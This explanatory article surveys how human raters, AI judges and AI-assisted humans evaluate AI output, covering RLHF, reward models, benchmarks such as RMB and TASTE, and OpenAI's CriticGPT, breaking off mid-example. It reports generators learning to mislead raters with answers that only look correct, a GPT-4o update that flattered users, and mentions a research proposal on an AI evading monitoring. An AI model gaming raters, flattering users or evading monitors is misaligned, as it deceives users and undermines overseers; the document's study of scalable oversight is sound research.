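# Human experts, AI judges and AI-assisted humans as evaluators of AI output

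## The evaluators, the tasks and how they are scored

Evaluating AI output means judging whether an answer, a summary or a piece of code that an AI system produced is correct, or whether it is better than another. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need these judgements to train and test their models. The generator is the AI model that produced the output, and the evaluator is whoever or whatever judges it. The evaluator can be a person, a second AI model, or a person who has read a second model's opinion.

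### How a judgement becomes training

Judgements matter so much because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which has five steps.

1. Developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on good examples of questions with answers, until it answers questions itself.
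2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
3. People read the answers and mark the ones they prefer.
4. Developers use those choices to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how well people would like the answer.
5. The generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

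Step 3 asks people to compare answers because, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, point out, judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing an ideal one. Step 4 commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

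e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A's score is one point higher, it has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the choices people made.

None of the five steps checks whether an answer is true. The generator gets better at producing answers that the reward model, which imitates the raters, scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a person short of time rates it as correct, and the score from an automatic stand-in for that person. Training optimizes the automatic score. This improves the answers as long as the three quantities agree, but when they disagree, the generator can gain reward by producing answers that only look correct.

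If raters have ten minutes per program and usually try it on two or three easy inputs, a program that handles those inputs but fails on large ones gets the same approval as a correct program, so training does not favour the correct one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. According to Lambert, when this happens the reward usually keeps rising during training, while the actual quality of the answers rises for a time and then declines.

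In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that several changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably added to the shift, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

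### Who does the judging

An unaided human is a rater who sees no AI opinion on the item, but who may use ordinary tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Human raters are the traditional standard, but they are expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

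That price difference explains much of the appeal of AI judges, language models that score outputs or choose between them. A judge is often a general-purpose model prompted to evaluate. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, with instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' order and length, give a brief explanation, and finish with A, B or a tie. Developers now use such verdicts to compare models, supply the reward in training and select training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of newer judges that run their own checks before reaching a verdict.

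Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. In training, random mistakes by many raters partly cancel out, but the generator can learn to exploit a mistake that a judge makes every time. Lambert also notes that language models tend to prefer their own answers over those of other models, which is a problem when the same model is both judge and generator.

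A critic writes out the flaws it sees in an answer, in plain language, for a person or another model to use. One example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the reason for building critics: people cannot easily spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors that people miss. Unlike a reward model's bare score, a critique contains claims that a reader can check against the answer.

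An assisted human sees the output of a critic or an AI judge and then gives the final judgement. The help may be a list of suspected errors, a verdict with a confidence level, or only some search results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this help, which changes what the person thinks, from routing, in which people and the AI judge separately and a rule picks whichever judgement is more likely to be right for each item.

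### Why a study needs all three

Most claims for AI assistance rest on a comparison between people with it and people without it. That comparison can mislead because it leaves out how well the AI does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example from a task on fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and people who saw an AI prediction were right 69% of the time. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so it would have been the better choice if only accuracy mattered.

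A study that compares assisted people only with the AI alone cannot show whether the assistance had any effect, because the people might have scored as well without it. If a study tests only people alone and the AI alone, it does not show how well they do together, which may not be the average of their separate scores. Some raters accept wrong AI verdicts that they would have rejected on their own. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it can make assisted people score lower than unassisted people.

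The three evaluators also have to judge the same items. If the AI judge gets the short questions and people get the long ones, a difference in their scores may come only from the questions. Using the same items also shows which ones each evaluator gets wrong, as well as how many. If a person and an AI judge are each right on 80 of 100 items and fail on the same 20, a rule that chooses between their answers can't get any of those 20 right. If they have no errors in common, at least one of them is right on every item, and a perfect rule for choosing between them would score 100. Their average scores are the same in both cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the overlap in errors.

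### Finding errors and choosing between answers

In error-finding, the evaluator sees one answer and has to notice and describe anything wrong with it. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. A correct solution builds n separate lists. The flawed version is shorter and looks natural, but it builds one list and refers to it n times, so a change to any of the lists appears in all of them. It would still pass a quick test that only counts the lists.

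In a preference task, the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests doing one quick run-through, picking the one or two points that matter most, and then resting. Many readers will prefer the second, gentler answer, though nobody can prove that it is better. Other pairs can be judged on facts, for example when two answers give different dates for the same treaty.

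To score an evaluator on either task, researchers need a gold label, the answer that they treat as correct. It may come from an automatic test, a planted error, or experts with plenty of time. For matters of taste, the gold label is what other people chose, so the score measures agreement rather than correctness. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs of answers (their inter-rater agreement), an AI judge that matches one person's choices 75% of the time does as well as a second person would. Guessing blindly between two answers gives 50% on average.

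The human baseline, the score that people get on the same items, also depends on who those people are, how much time they have and what tools they use. McAleese and colleagues took their baseline from experienced paid contractors, and they think that some people could surely beat the models. Any claim that an AI judge is better than humans therefore depends on which humans it was compared with, and under what conditions.

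### Accuracy, catch rate and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of items on which the evaluator agrees with the gold label. It is usually enough for a preference task. It can be nearly useless for error-finding, because if most answers have no errors, an evaluator that never flags one will still score well.

If 10 of 100 answers contain an error, a rater who approves all of them without reading scores 90% accuracy against the gold labels but finds none of the errors. Google's online machine learning course gives a similar example with 100 tumours, nine of them malignant. A program that identifies one of the malignant tumours and wrongly flags one benign tumour is 91% accurate, the same as a program that always predicts "benign".

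Two other measures expose the careless rater. The catch rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of real errors that the evaluator reports. A false alarm is a reported error that is not one. For the same 100 answers, three raters might compare like this:

| Rater | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
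| Flags 20 answers, 8 of them rightly | 8 of 10 | 12 | 86% | 80% |
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% |

The rater in the middle row is clearly the most useful of the three, yet has a lower accuracy than the one who never looked. The catch rate isn't enough on its own either, because a rater who objects to everything, as in the bottom row, gets a perfect one. The right balance between missed errors and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. In training, a missed error rewards the generator for a flawed answer, while a false alarm marks down a good answer or wastes the time of whoever has to check it.

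Written critiques are harder to score because one critique can contain several claims. McAleese and colleagues give the hypothetical example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two accurate but minor points. The first is arguably more useful, and a single number can't adequately describe both. Researchers therefore tend to assess separately whether a critique found the important error and whether it invented one (also called a hallucinated problem).

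### Complementarity

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together score higher than the better of the two alone. In the formal version, which *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) credits to Hemmer and colleagues, the team's measured error must be strictly lower than the smaller of the two separate errors:

error(team) < min(error(human), error(AI)).

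The hotel reviews fail this test, since 69% is below 73%. Sorting pictures of birds, a task from the same experiment, passes it. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result synergy and use augmentation for the weaker result, in which the team beats the unaided human. Augmentation still matters where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, because the AI cannot be used alone.

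*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that the definition gives a yes-or-no result that applies only to a given task and set of items. A one-point margin counts the same as a ten-point margin, and success with birds does not guarantee success with computer code. In the paper's account, the team can also reach an answer that neither member gave alone, whereas routing can only pass on one of two existing answers. For example, a critic's half-right remark may lead a rater to the real error.

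### Evaluator lag

Evaluator lag is the fall in evaluators' ability to judge outputs correctly as generators improve and their outputs get longer and more intricate. McAleese and colleagues expected in 2024 that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess some model outputs reliably. They thought assistance from AI critics might help because critics improve along with the models they are built from, while human intelligence does not.

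A study of whether assistance slows the lag needs at least two generators of different strength, with comparable raters and tasks, because it has to measure a rate of change. Suppose unaided raters catch 60% of one generator's errors and 40% of its successor's. If assisted raters go from 80% to 60%, assistance has helped both times but has not slowed the fall, since both groups lost 20 points. If they go from 80% to 75%, it has slowed the fall. An experiment on one generator can show only that assistance helps at that moment.

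Accuracy is misleading here because it depends on how often the generator makes errors. If a better generator makes errors in 2 answers out of 100 instead of 10, the rater who approves everything rises from 90% to 98% accuracy without judging any better. A careful rater's work also gets harder. The rater in the middle row of the table, with the same habits, would now raise about 13 false alarms for every one or two errors caught.

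This comparison should also include the AI judge alone. Raters who copy an AI judge will seem to keep pace with the generator for as long as the judge does, and their scores may even rise from one generation to the next, but they add nothing that would reveal the judge's mistakes.

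## Human baselines on preference and reward-model benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare reward models and AI judges. Researchers use "human baseline" for three measurements on benchmarks, which support different conclusions about AI judges.

Many preference benchmarks use human choices as labels, so the human baseline is inter-rater agreement. An AI judge that reaches this baseline can stand in for a second rater. Showing that a judge is better than people is much harder with such labels, because a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong whenever the human label is mistaken.

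Other benchmarks take their labels from another source, often a strong AI model, and have people check a sample. This check helps developers judge whether the labels are good enough to use. It doesn't show how people compare with the models on the leaderboard, because a person who rejects a wrong label counts as disagreeing with it, just like a person who misread the question.

Researchers can also give people and models the same items and score both against a gold label that neither supplied, such as the result of running a program. Only this comparison directly measures whether an AI judge is more accurate than people.

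### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between two raters is not the same as accuracy, but simple arithmetic connects them. Suppose two people each choose the better of two answers. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

| How often two raters agree | Implied accuracy of each rater |
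|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 77% | 87% |
| 86% | 92% |

Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either rater can make them disagree. Two people who agree on 70% of pairs may each be right on 82% of them.

The same reasoning gives an AI judge's expected score. If the rater is right with probability p and the judge with probability q, the judge matches the rater's labels with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A perfect judge would match a rater who is right 82% of the time on only 82% of the items. A judge that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than that rater but would match the rater's labels on only 76% of the items. A second human rater who is also right 82% of the time would match on 70%.

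The formula assumes that all items are equally hard. If 40 of 100 pairs are obvious and the other 60 are so difficult that both raters guess, they agree on the 40 obvious pairs and about 30 of the others, which makes 70% agreement. Each rater is also right on about 70 pairs, not the 82 that the formula implies. If raters do at least as well as a coin flip on every kind of item, 70% agreement is compatible with any accuracy between 70% and 82%, and the formula gives the top of that range.

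Shared biases distort the accuracy estimate more. If two raters both favour longer answers, they make the same mistakes, and each one counts as agreement. Two people who are wrong on the same 20 pairs and right on the other 80 agree 100% of the time, so the formula puts their accuracy at 100% instead of 80%.

Some comparisons have no true answer. Suppose 82% of readers prefer the gentler of two replies to a worried student. Two readers picked at random will agree about 70% of the time, as in the table, but the 18% in the minority have made no mistake. On a benchmark full of such pairs, an AI judge that always picks the more popular reply would match a random reader 82% of the time. It would beat the human agreement rate by predicting the majority's taste, without detecting anything that people miss.

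### RMB and its student auditors

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for reward models made up of more than 17,000 pairs of answers. The questions came mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and 14 language models of varying strength wrote the answers. Some pairs test whether a reward model picks the more helpful answer, and others, which start from requests that could lead to harm, test whether it picks the more harmless one.

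GPT-4 made the labels by listing up to five features that a good answer to each question should have, then scoring every answer from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Two answers with different scores became a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the correct choice. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 or more, to keep the pairs from being too easy.

They then asked three students to judge 200 pairs drawn from their own data and from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that pools existing preference data on chat, reasoning and safety. The students, who could not call a tie, agreed with GPT-4's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. They agreed with RewardBench's labels on 74.8% and 89.1%, and with one another on 70% and 86%.

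On helpfulness, GPT-4's labels matched the students slightly better than the students matched each other, which is about as well as labels on a matter of judgement can be expected to do. On harmlessness, two students agreed 86% of the time, but GPT-4 agreed with the students only 78% of the time, so a student would probably have made better labels than GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench tests an easier distinction, whether a model refused or complied, while some of their own pairs contain two harmless answers of different quality. That may explain why RewardBench's labels did better, but it does not explain the gap between GPT-4 and the students unless the students agreed much less on the new pairs than on RewardBench's.

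By the formula, the students' agreement implies an accuracy of about 82% on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. GPT-4's implied accuracy on helpfulness depends on what the 75.4% measures. If it is GPT-4's average agreement with a single student, the implied accuracy is about 90%. If it is GPT-4's agreement with the majority vote of three students, which is more reliable than one student's label, the implied accuracy is about 81%. GPT-4 is therefore clearly better than a student under the first reading but no better under the second.

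These estimates also assume independent judgements, but the students' judgements were not independent of the AI's. Before choosing, each student read GPT-4's list of key features and five more from Claude 3 Opus, then picked the five that seemed most important. The students never saw GPT-4's scores, but they were not entirely unaided. Reading the same AI-written criteria probably pushed them towards agreement with one another and with GPT-4.

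The pairs also varied in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues had two other language models each judge every pair ten times. The students agreed with one another on 66% of the pairs where these 20 verdicts were most divided, and on 79% of the pairs where the verdicts were nearly unanimous. The 82% for helpfulness is therefore probably too high.

In a separate check, the researchers kept only pairs on which all three students agreed. GPT-4's labels matched the students' on 84.7% of the helpfulness pairs and 97.6% of the harmlessness pairs. Dropping contested pairs removes much of the noise in the human labels but also many of the hard pairs, so it would raise both figures even if GPT-4's judgement stayed the same.

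RMB's leaderboard ranks 19 models and has no human row. Adding the students' 75.4% would be misleading because the benchmark's labels record which answer GPT-4 preferred. On helpfulness pairs, 12 of the 19 models score higher than the students, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches 83.8%, but this shows only that those models are better at predicting GPT-4's preferences. Language models may share habits of judgement that students lack, which would raise the models' scores on these labels.

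### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

When no test or expert panel can settle which option is better, the only labels are human opinions, and researchers first have to find opinions that other people share. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety proposals. Evaluators read two proposals and try to pick the one that experienced researchers prefer.

The starting point was 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. For each proposal, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have prompted it. The model then generated 80 new proposals for each of 45 of these questions, and several rounds of automatic selection reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all. Each was about 200 to 250 words long. One is about whether an AI system trying to evade monitoring would gain anything from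 details it can observe while running, such as delays in the responses.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the kind of idea a language model typically produces and 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. Four people scored each set of three. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

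The researchers' first opinions agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only opinions held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues calculated the 68% by comparing each opinion with those of the two raters outside that discussion, so the gain does not come from partners persuading each other.

Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fell from 53% to 49% across all confidence levels and from 49% to 42% among raters of medium confidence. Agreement rose only for strongly confident opinions, from 59% to 68%, and these covered 65 of more than 350 comparisons. The procedure found a minority of cases on which researchers share a view and left out the rest, on which they apparently do not.

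Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the gold label. This filter left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs built from 50 proposals.

For the human baseline, Baig and colleagues checked each gold label against scores from researchers outside the labeller's discussion. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so they drew one outsider's score for each and took the higher-scoring proposal as the human choice. These choices matched the gold labels on 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. A more conventional measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

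In this setup the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly distinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the ranking of the models below it means very little.

The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues had to drop some pairs to limit each proposal to ten appearances, and when they chose those pairs at random instead, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. They also tested the confidence and score-gap filters on the same ratings that supply the baseline, which may have slightly inflated the human figure. However, they think 77% is a little too low because people use a five-point scale differently. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but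 its size is uncertain.

The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. A model that failed to predict the top two contributors' tastes would do badly on TASTE even if it agreed with most of the field. The comparison with other raters only partly guards against this, because all ten came from two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre, and may share assumptions about what good research looks like.

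#### Why the models did badly

Some of the models' failures came from rewarding proposals for answering the question that had prompted them. Both the models and the researchers were instructed to judge the ideas themselves, not how well each proposal answered the question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

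Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs, much worse than guessing would do. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, although the benchmark averages over both orders.

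The selection of proposals may have made the benchmark harder for AI judges. Language models had already picked the best three of every 80 proposals, which mostly removed those with weaknesses that a language model can easily see. The remaining differences in quality were more likely to be ones that AI judges overlook. A benchmark built from unselected proposals might show a smaller gap.

The models' scores also depend on reasoning effort and on what the prompt includes. Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning before answering and 60% at its maximum effort. Without the scoring instructions, it scored 46%. Another model, Kimi K3, reached 66% with both the instructions and examples of the researchers' past preferences, above Fable 5's headline score. However, Baig and colleagues judged from the models' written explanations that the examples mostly taught the models crude rules, such as which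 techniques a given researcher likes.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

#### Little time on both sides

Both results describe quick opinions, and more considered opinions might differ. The researchers spent 90 minutes alone on 15 proposals and another 60 minutes discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. People who allocate real research money would read the related papers first. The models usually wrote no more than a few thousand words of reasoning and could not search the literature.

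Only the researchers discussed their judgements with a colleague, so it would be more accurate to say that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. Researchers working alone barely agreed with each other. Two copies of a model could debate in the same way. Arguably, a model able to reason at length should get most of that benefit by itself, and Fable 5's improvement with effort fits that view. But the other models tested at several levels of effort did not improve consistently, so it remains open whether longer reasoning can provide most of the benefit of discussion.

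### Journal editors and management research

TASTE takes its labels from the same small group that supplies its human baseline. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a label from outside the panel, the journal in which a piece of research appeared. This label is imperfect, but it allows something close to a head-to-head test of taste.

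The benchmark consists of 120 short pitches, each based on an article published after June 2025 in one of 19 management journals. Each pitch gives only the article's research question and theory, leaving out the methods, the results, and the names of the authors and journal. Management specialists on the research team sorted the journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited, and the benchmark has 30 pitches from each. The evaluator has to name the right tier, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

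Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members each rated eight pitches, and on average they named the right tier 36.2% of the time. When Gong and colleagues took the most common answer for each pitch, the editors got 41.6% right. That figure covers only the 89 pitches without a tied vote, while the models had to answer all 120. Ties are likely to be more common on difficult pitches, so leaving them out probably raises the editors' score.

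Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 38.8%, which is within the margin of error of the editors' vote. Much of the models' error came from leniency. Six models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, made a large difference. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 earlier management pitches, each labeled with the tier of the journal that had published it. The four models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, all well above both the editors and the best of the eleven leading models. The highest score came from Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download and run cheaply.

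The small model learned from thousands of examples which kinds of topic and theory end up in which journals, which is what the test measures, while the editors were judging whether the ideas were good. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has better scientific judgement than the editors. Journals also consider the strength of the evidence, which the pitches left out, and some strong ideas appear in modest journals because the data were weak or the author was impatient. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for how a field judges work, not as a measure of the idea's true quality.

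The researchers offer evidence that the models learned more than surface wording. Before fine-tuning, the models scored close to chance, though their training data probably included plenty about which journals are prestigious. A version trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020 still reached 46.7%. But when the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so at least that model relied heavily on the form of the full text. The larger GPT-4.1 fell less, from 55.0% to 49.2%.

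#### Naming a tier and choosing a winner

The task format matters as much as the choice of judge. Gong and colleagues also gave models 300 pairs of pitches and asked which pitch in each pair was better. Three leading models that had not been fine-tuned scored between 74% and 79%, against 50% for guessing, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 84.3%. The same leading models had looked almost useless at assigning pitches to tiers. Evidently they had a fair idea of which pitch was stronger but put the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places, which doesn't show up when a model only has to pick the better of two pitches.

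Similarly, the editors' agreement on exact tiers was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, they scored 0.307. They had a rough shared sense of which pitches were better but disagreed about where "strong" ends and "exceptional" begins.

The editors rated pitches one at a time, so the comparison task has no direct human score, and the 41.6% cannot serve as one. An AI judge that chooses between two answers, as it does when it supplies preferences for training, needs a human baseline from people who also chose between two answers.

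The results on management pairs look very different from those on TASTE, where most models chose no better than chance. One possible reason is that the management labels reflect many years of decisions by journals and their reviewers, while TASTE's labels reflect the preferences of a handful of researchers. Another is that the management pitches come from human work of widely varying standing, while TASTE's proposals come from a single model, and other filters had already removed its weaker output.

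### What moves a human baseline

Using more skilled evaluators may raise a human baseline only slightly. Gong and colleagues also recruited 174 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for the management test. Individually they averaged 31.7%, about 4.5 percentage points below the editors, but their majority vote reached 40.8%, almost the same as the editors'. Among the editors, neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would do well.

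Confidence did not help to identify the better editors either, whereas in TASTE, filtering for strong confidence was essential. Discussion may explain the difference, since TASTE's strongly confident raters agreed with others only 59% of the time before they discussed their ratings. People who have just had to defend a view to a colleague may have a better idea of how sure they should be.

Majority voting raises a baseline when raters make different mistakes. If three people are each right 82% of the time on a two-way choice and err independently, their majority is right about 91% of the time, and a majority of five is right about 96% of the time. Three people who are each right 62% of the time reach only about 68%. Voting can't correct mistakes that all the raters make. In the management test, the junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings per pitch and the editors about three. When Gong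 and colleagues drew junior panels as small as the editors' panels, the juniors' accuracy was still indistinguishable from the editors'.

The time raters spend affects how many careless errors they make. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their raters and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both had found the text confusing. More time or a second reading could resolve many of these disagreements. The management study dropped junior raters who spent less than a minute per pitch, which guards against the worst carelessness but still allows a very quick reading.

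Tools would help with other disagreements. In 9% of the TASTE cases, one rater did not know about relevant earlier work that a literature search might have found. But 23% came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Searching would not settle those, so a baseline made from such judgements has a limit well below 100% under any conditions.

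Pay affects how raters spend their time. RMB paid students more for completing more pairs, which rewards speed. The management raters received 100 yuan (a token sum for a senior editor), access to a research tool, or both. TASTE paid its researchers professional rates. None of these studies varied the payment, so they can't show how much it matters. The same uncertainty applies to baselines from paid online crowds, which are common in fact-checking experiments.

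The editors' 41.6% came from a vote, while the leading models' 31.1% is the average accuracy of single answers. Gong and colleagues sampled each model eight times per pitch but did not base this figure on a vote among the eight answers. A fairer comparison uses the average individual editor's accuracy of 36.2%, which reduces the editors' lead from about ten points to five.

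## Experiments with planted bugs: CriticGPT

Researchers can calculate an evaluator's catch rate only if they know how many errors there were. With ordinary answers they don't, because an error that every reader misses doesn't show up in the ratings. One way around this is to plant errors. Someone inserts a flaw into an answer, writes down what it is, and gives the answer to a reviewer who hasn't seen the note. The note serves as the gold label, which neither the reviewer nor the AI under test helped write.

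The flaws people plant may differ in kind from those that language models produce by accident, so a reviewer who is good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding accidental ones. Someone also has to judge whether the reviewer's other complaints are justified or false alarms, because the planter's note covers only the planted flaw and the answer may contain problems that the planter never noticed.

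### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI's first critic models worked on summaries of short stories, encyclopedia entries and news articles. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to imitate human-written critiques. In one example, a question asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king. The answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom is in a video game.

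In the assistance experiment, paid labellers received a question about a long text and a summary that answered it. They had to list as many flaws as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Half also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing an honest job, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

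Assisted labellers listed about 50% more flaws than unaided labellers and took about as long. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the number of serious ones also rose. Assisted labellers criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unaided labellers, and gave those summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

A false critique raises the count as much as a true one, so this increase could simply mean that labellers had become gullible. But assisted labellers also found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, against 27% for unaided labellers, each give or take five points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged every critique of them, and considered 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, against 73% for the unaided group. Valid critiques therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

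The critic managed this even though, in a separate comparison, raters found its critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones. An assistant apparently doesn't have to be better than the person it assists, as long as it notices some things that the person would miss. But every condition in the experiment included a labeller, so we can't tell from the results how much people added to the model's list. Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

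Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. OpenAI considered the task easy, since a person can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people to compare answers, but found that harder to work with. They chose error-finding partly because they expected the effect of assistance to be easiest to measure there.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

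In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code. They took questions and ChatGPT's answers from the company's training pipeline, selected answers that were at least half Python, and kept only the largest block of code in each. Most of the training data then went through the following steps.

1. A contractor edits the code to insert a subtle bug, and explains the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work.
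2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor should plant a trickier one.
3. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The form doesn't show who wrote which. It asks whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any severe problem, nitpicked or invented a problem, and how good it was overall.
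4. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
5. OpenAI trains a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
6. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search generates many critiques and picks one.

Steps 3 to 5 are the method that produced ChatGPT, applied to critiques instead of answers. Step 2 was not a strict rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. OpenAI replaced the critic in that step twice as better versions became available.

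The blinding in step 3 was imperfect, because contractors could presumably recognise their own explanation. They tended to rate it higher than independent raters did. For the final evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure nobody rated a critique they had written.

Pairs of contractors agreed more about which critique was better when planted bugs gave them something particular to look for. They often disagreed when they compared critiques of low-rated code with no described bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model.

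McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training (the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text) to miss as few planted bugs as the trained critic. They got this figure by extending a trend line well beyond the models they tested, and it applies to the kind of bug the critic was trained on.

#### Choosing how much to complain

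Long critiques catch more bugs than short ones, but they also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. OpenAI can use the search in step 6 to choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic.

A critique from CriticGPT consists of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, and generates four versions of what follows. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation onto each, and generates four continuations of both. After four rounds this yields 28 candidates. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

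reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per comment, the short critique has the higher total (1.10 to 0.95), but with a bonus of 0.2 the long one does (1.7 to 1.4). The reward model's score keeps the search from filling critiques with weak comments, because these lower the score by more than the bonus raises the total. At OpenAI's standard setting, critiques had four comments on average.

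#### The "/safedir" example

One task asked for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution worked out the file's full path and checked that it started with the text "/safedir". This check looks reasonable and passes the obvious test of rejecting a file in "/home".

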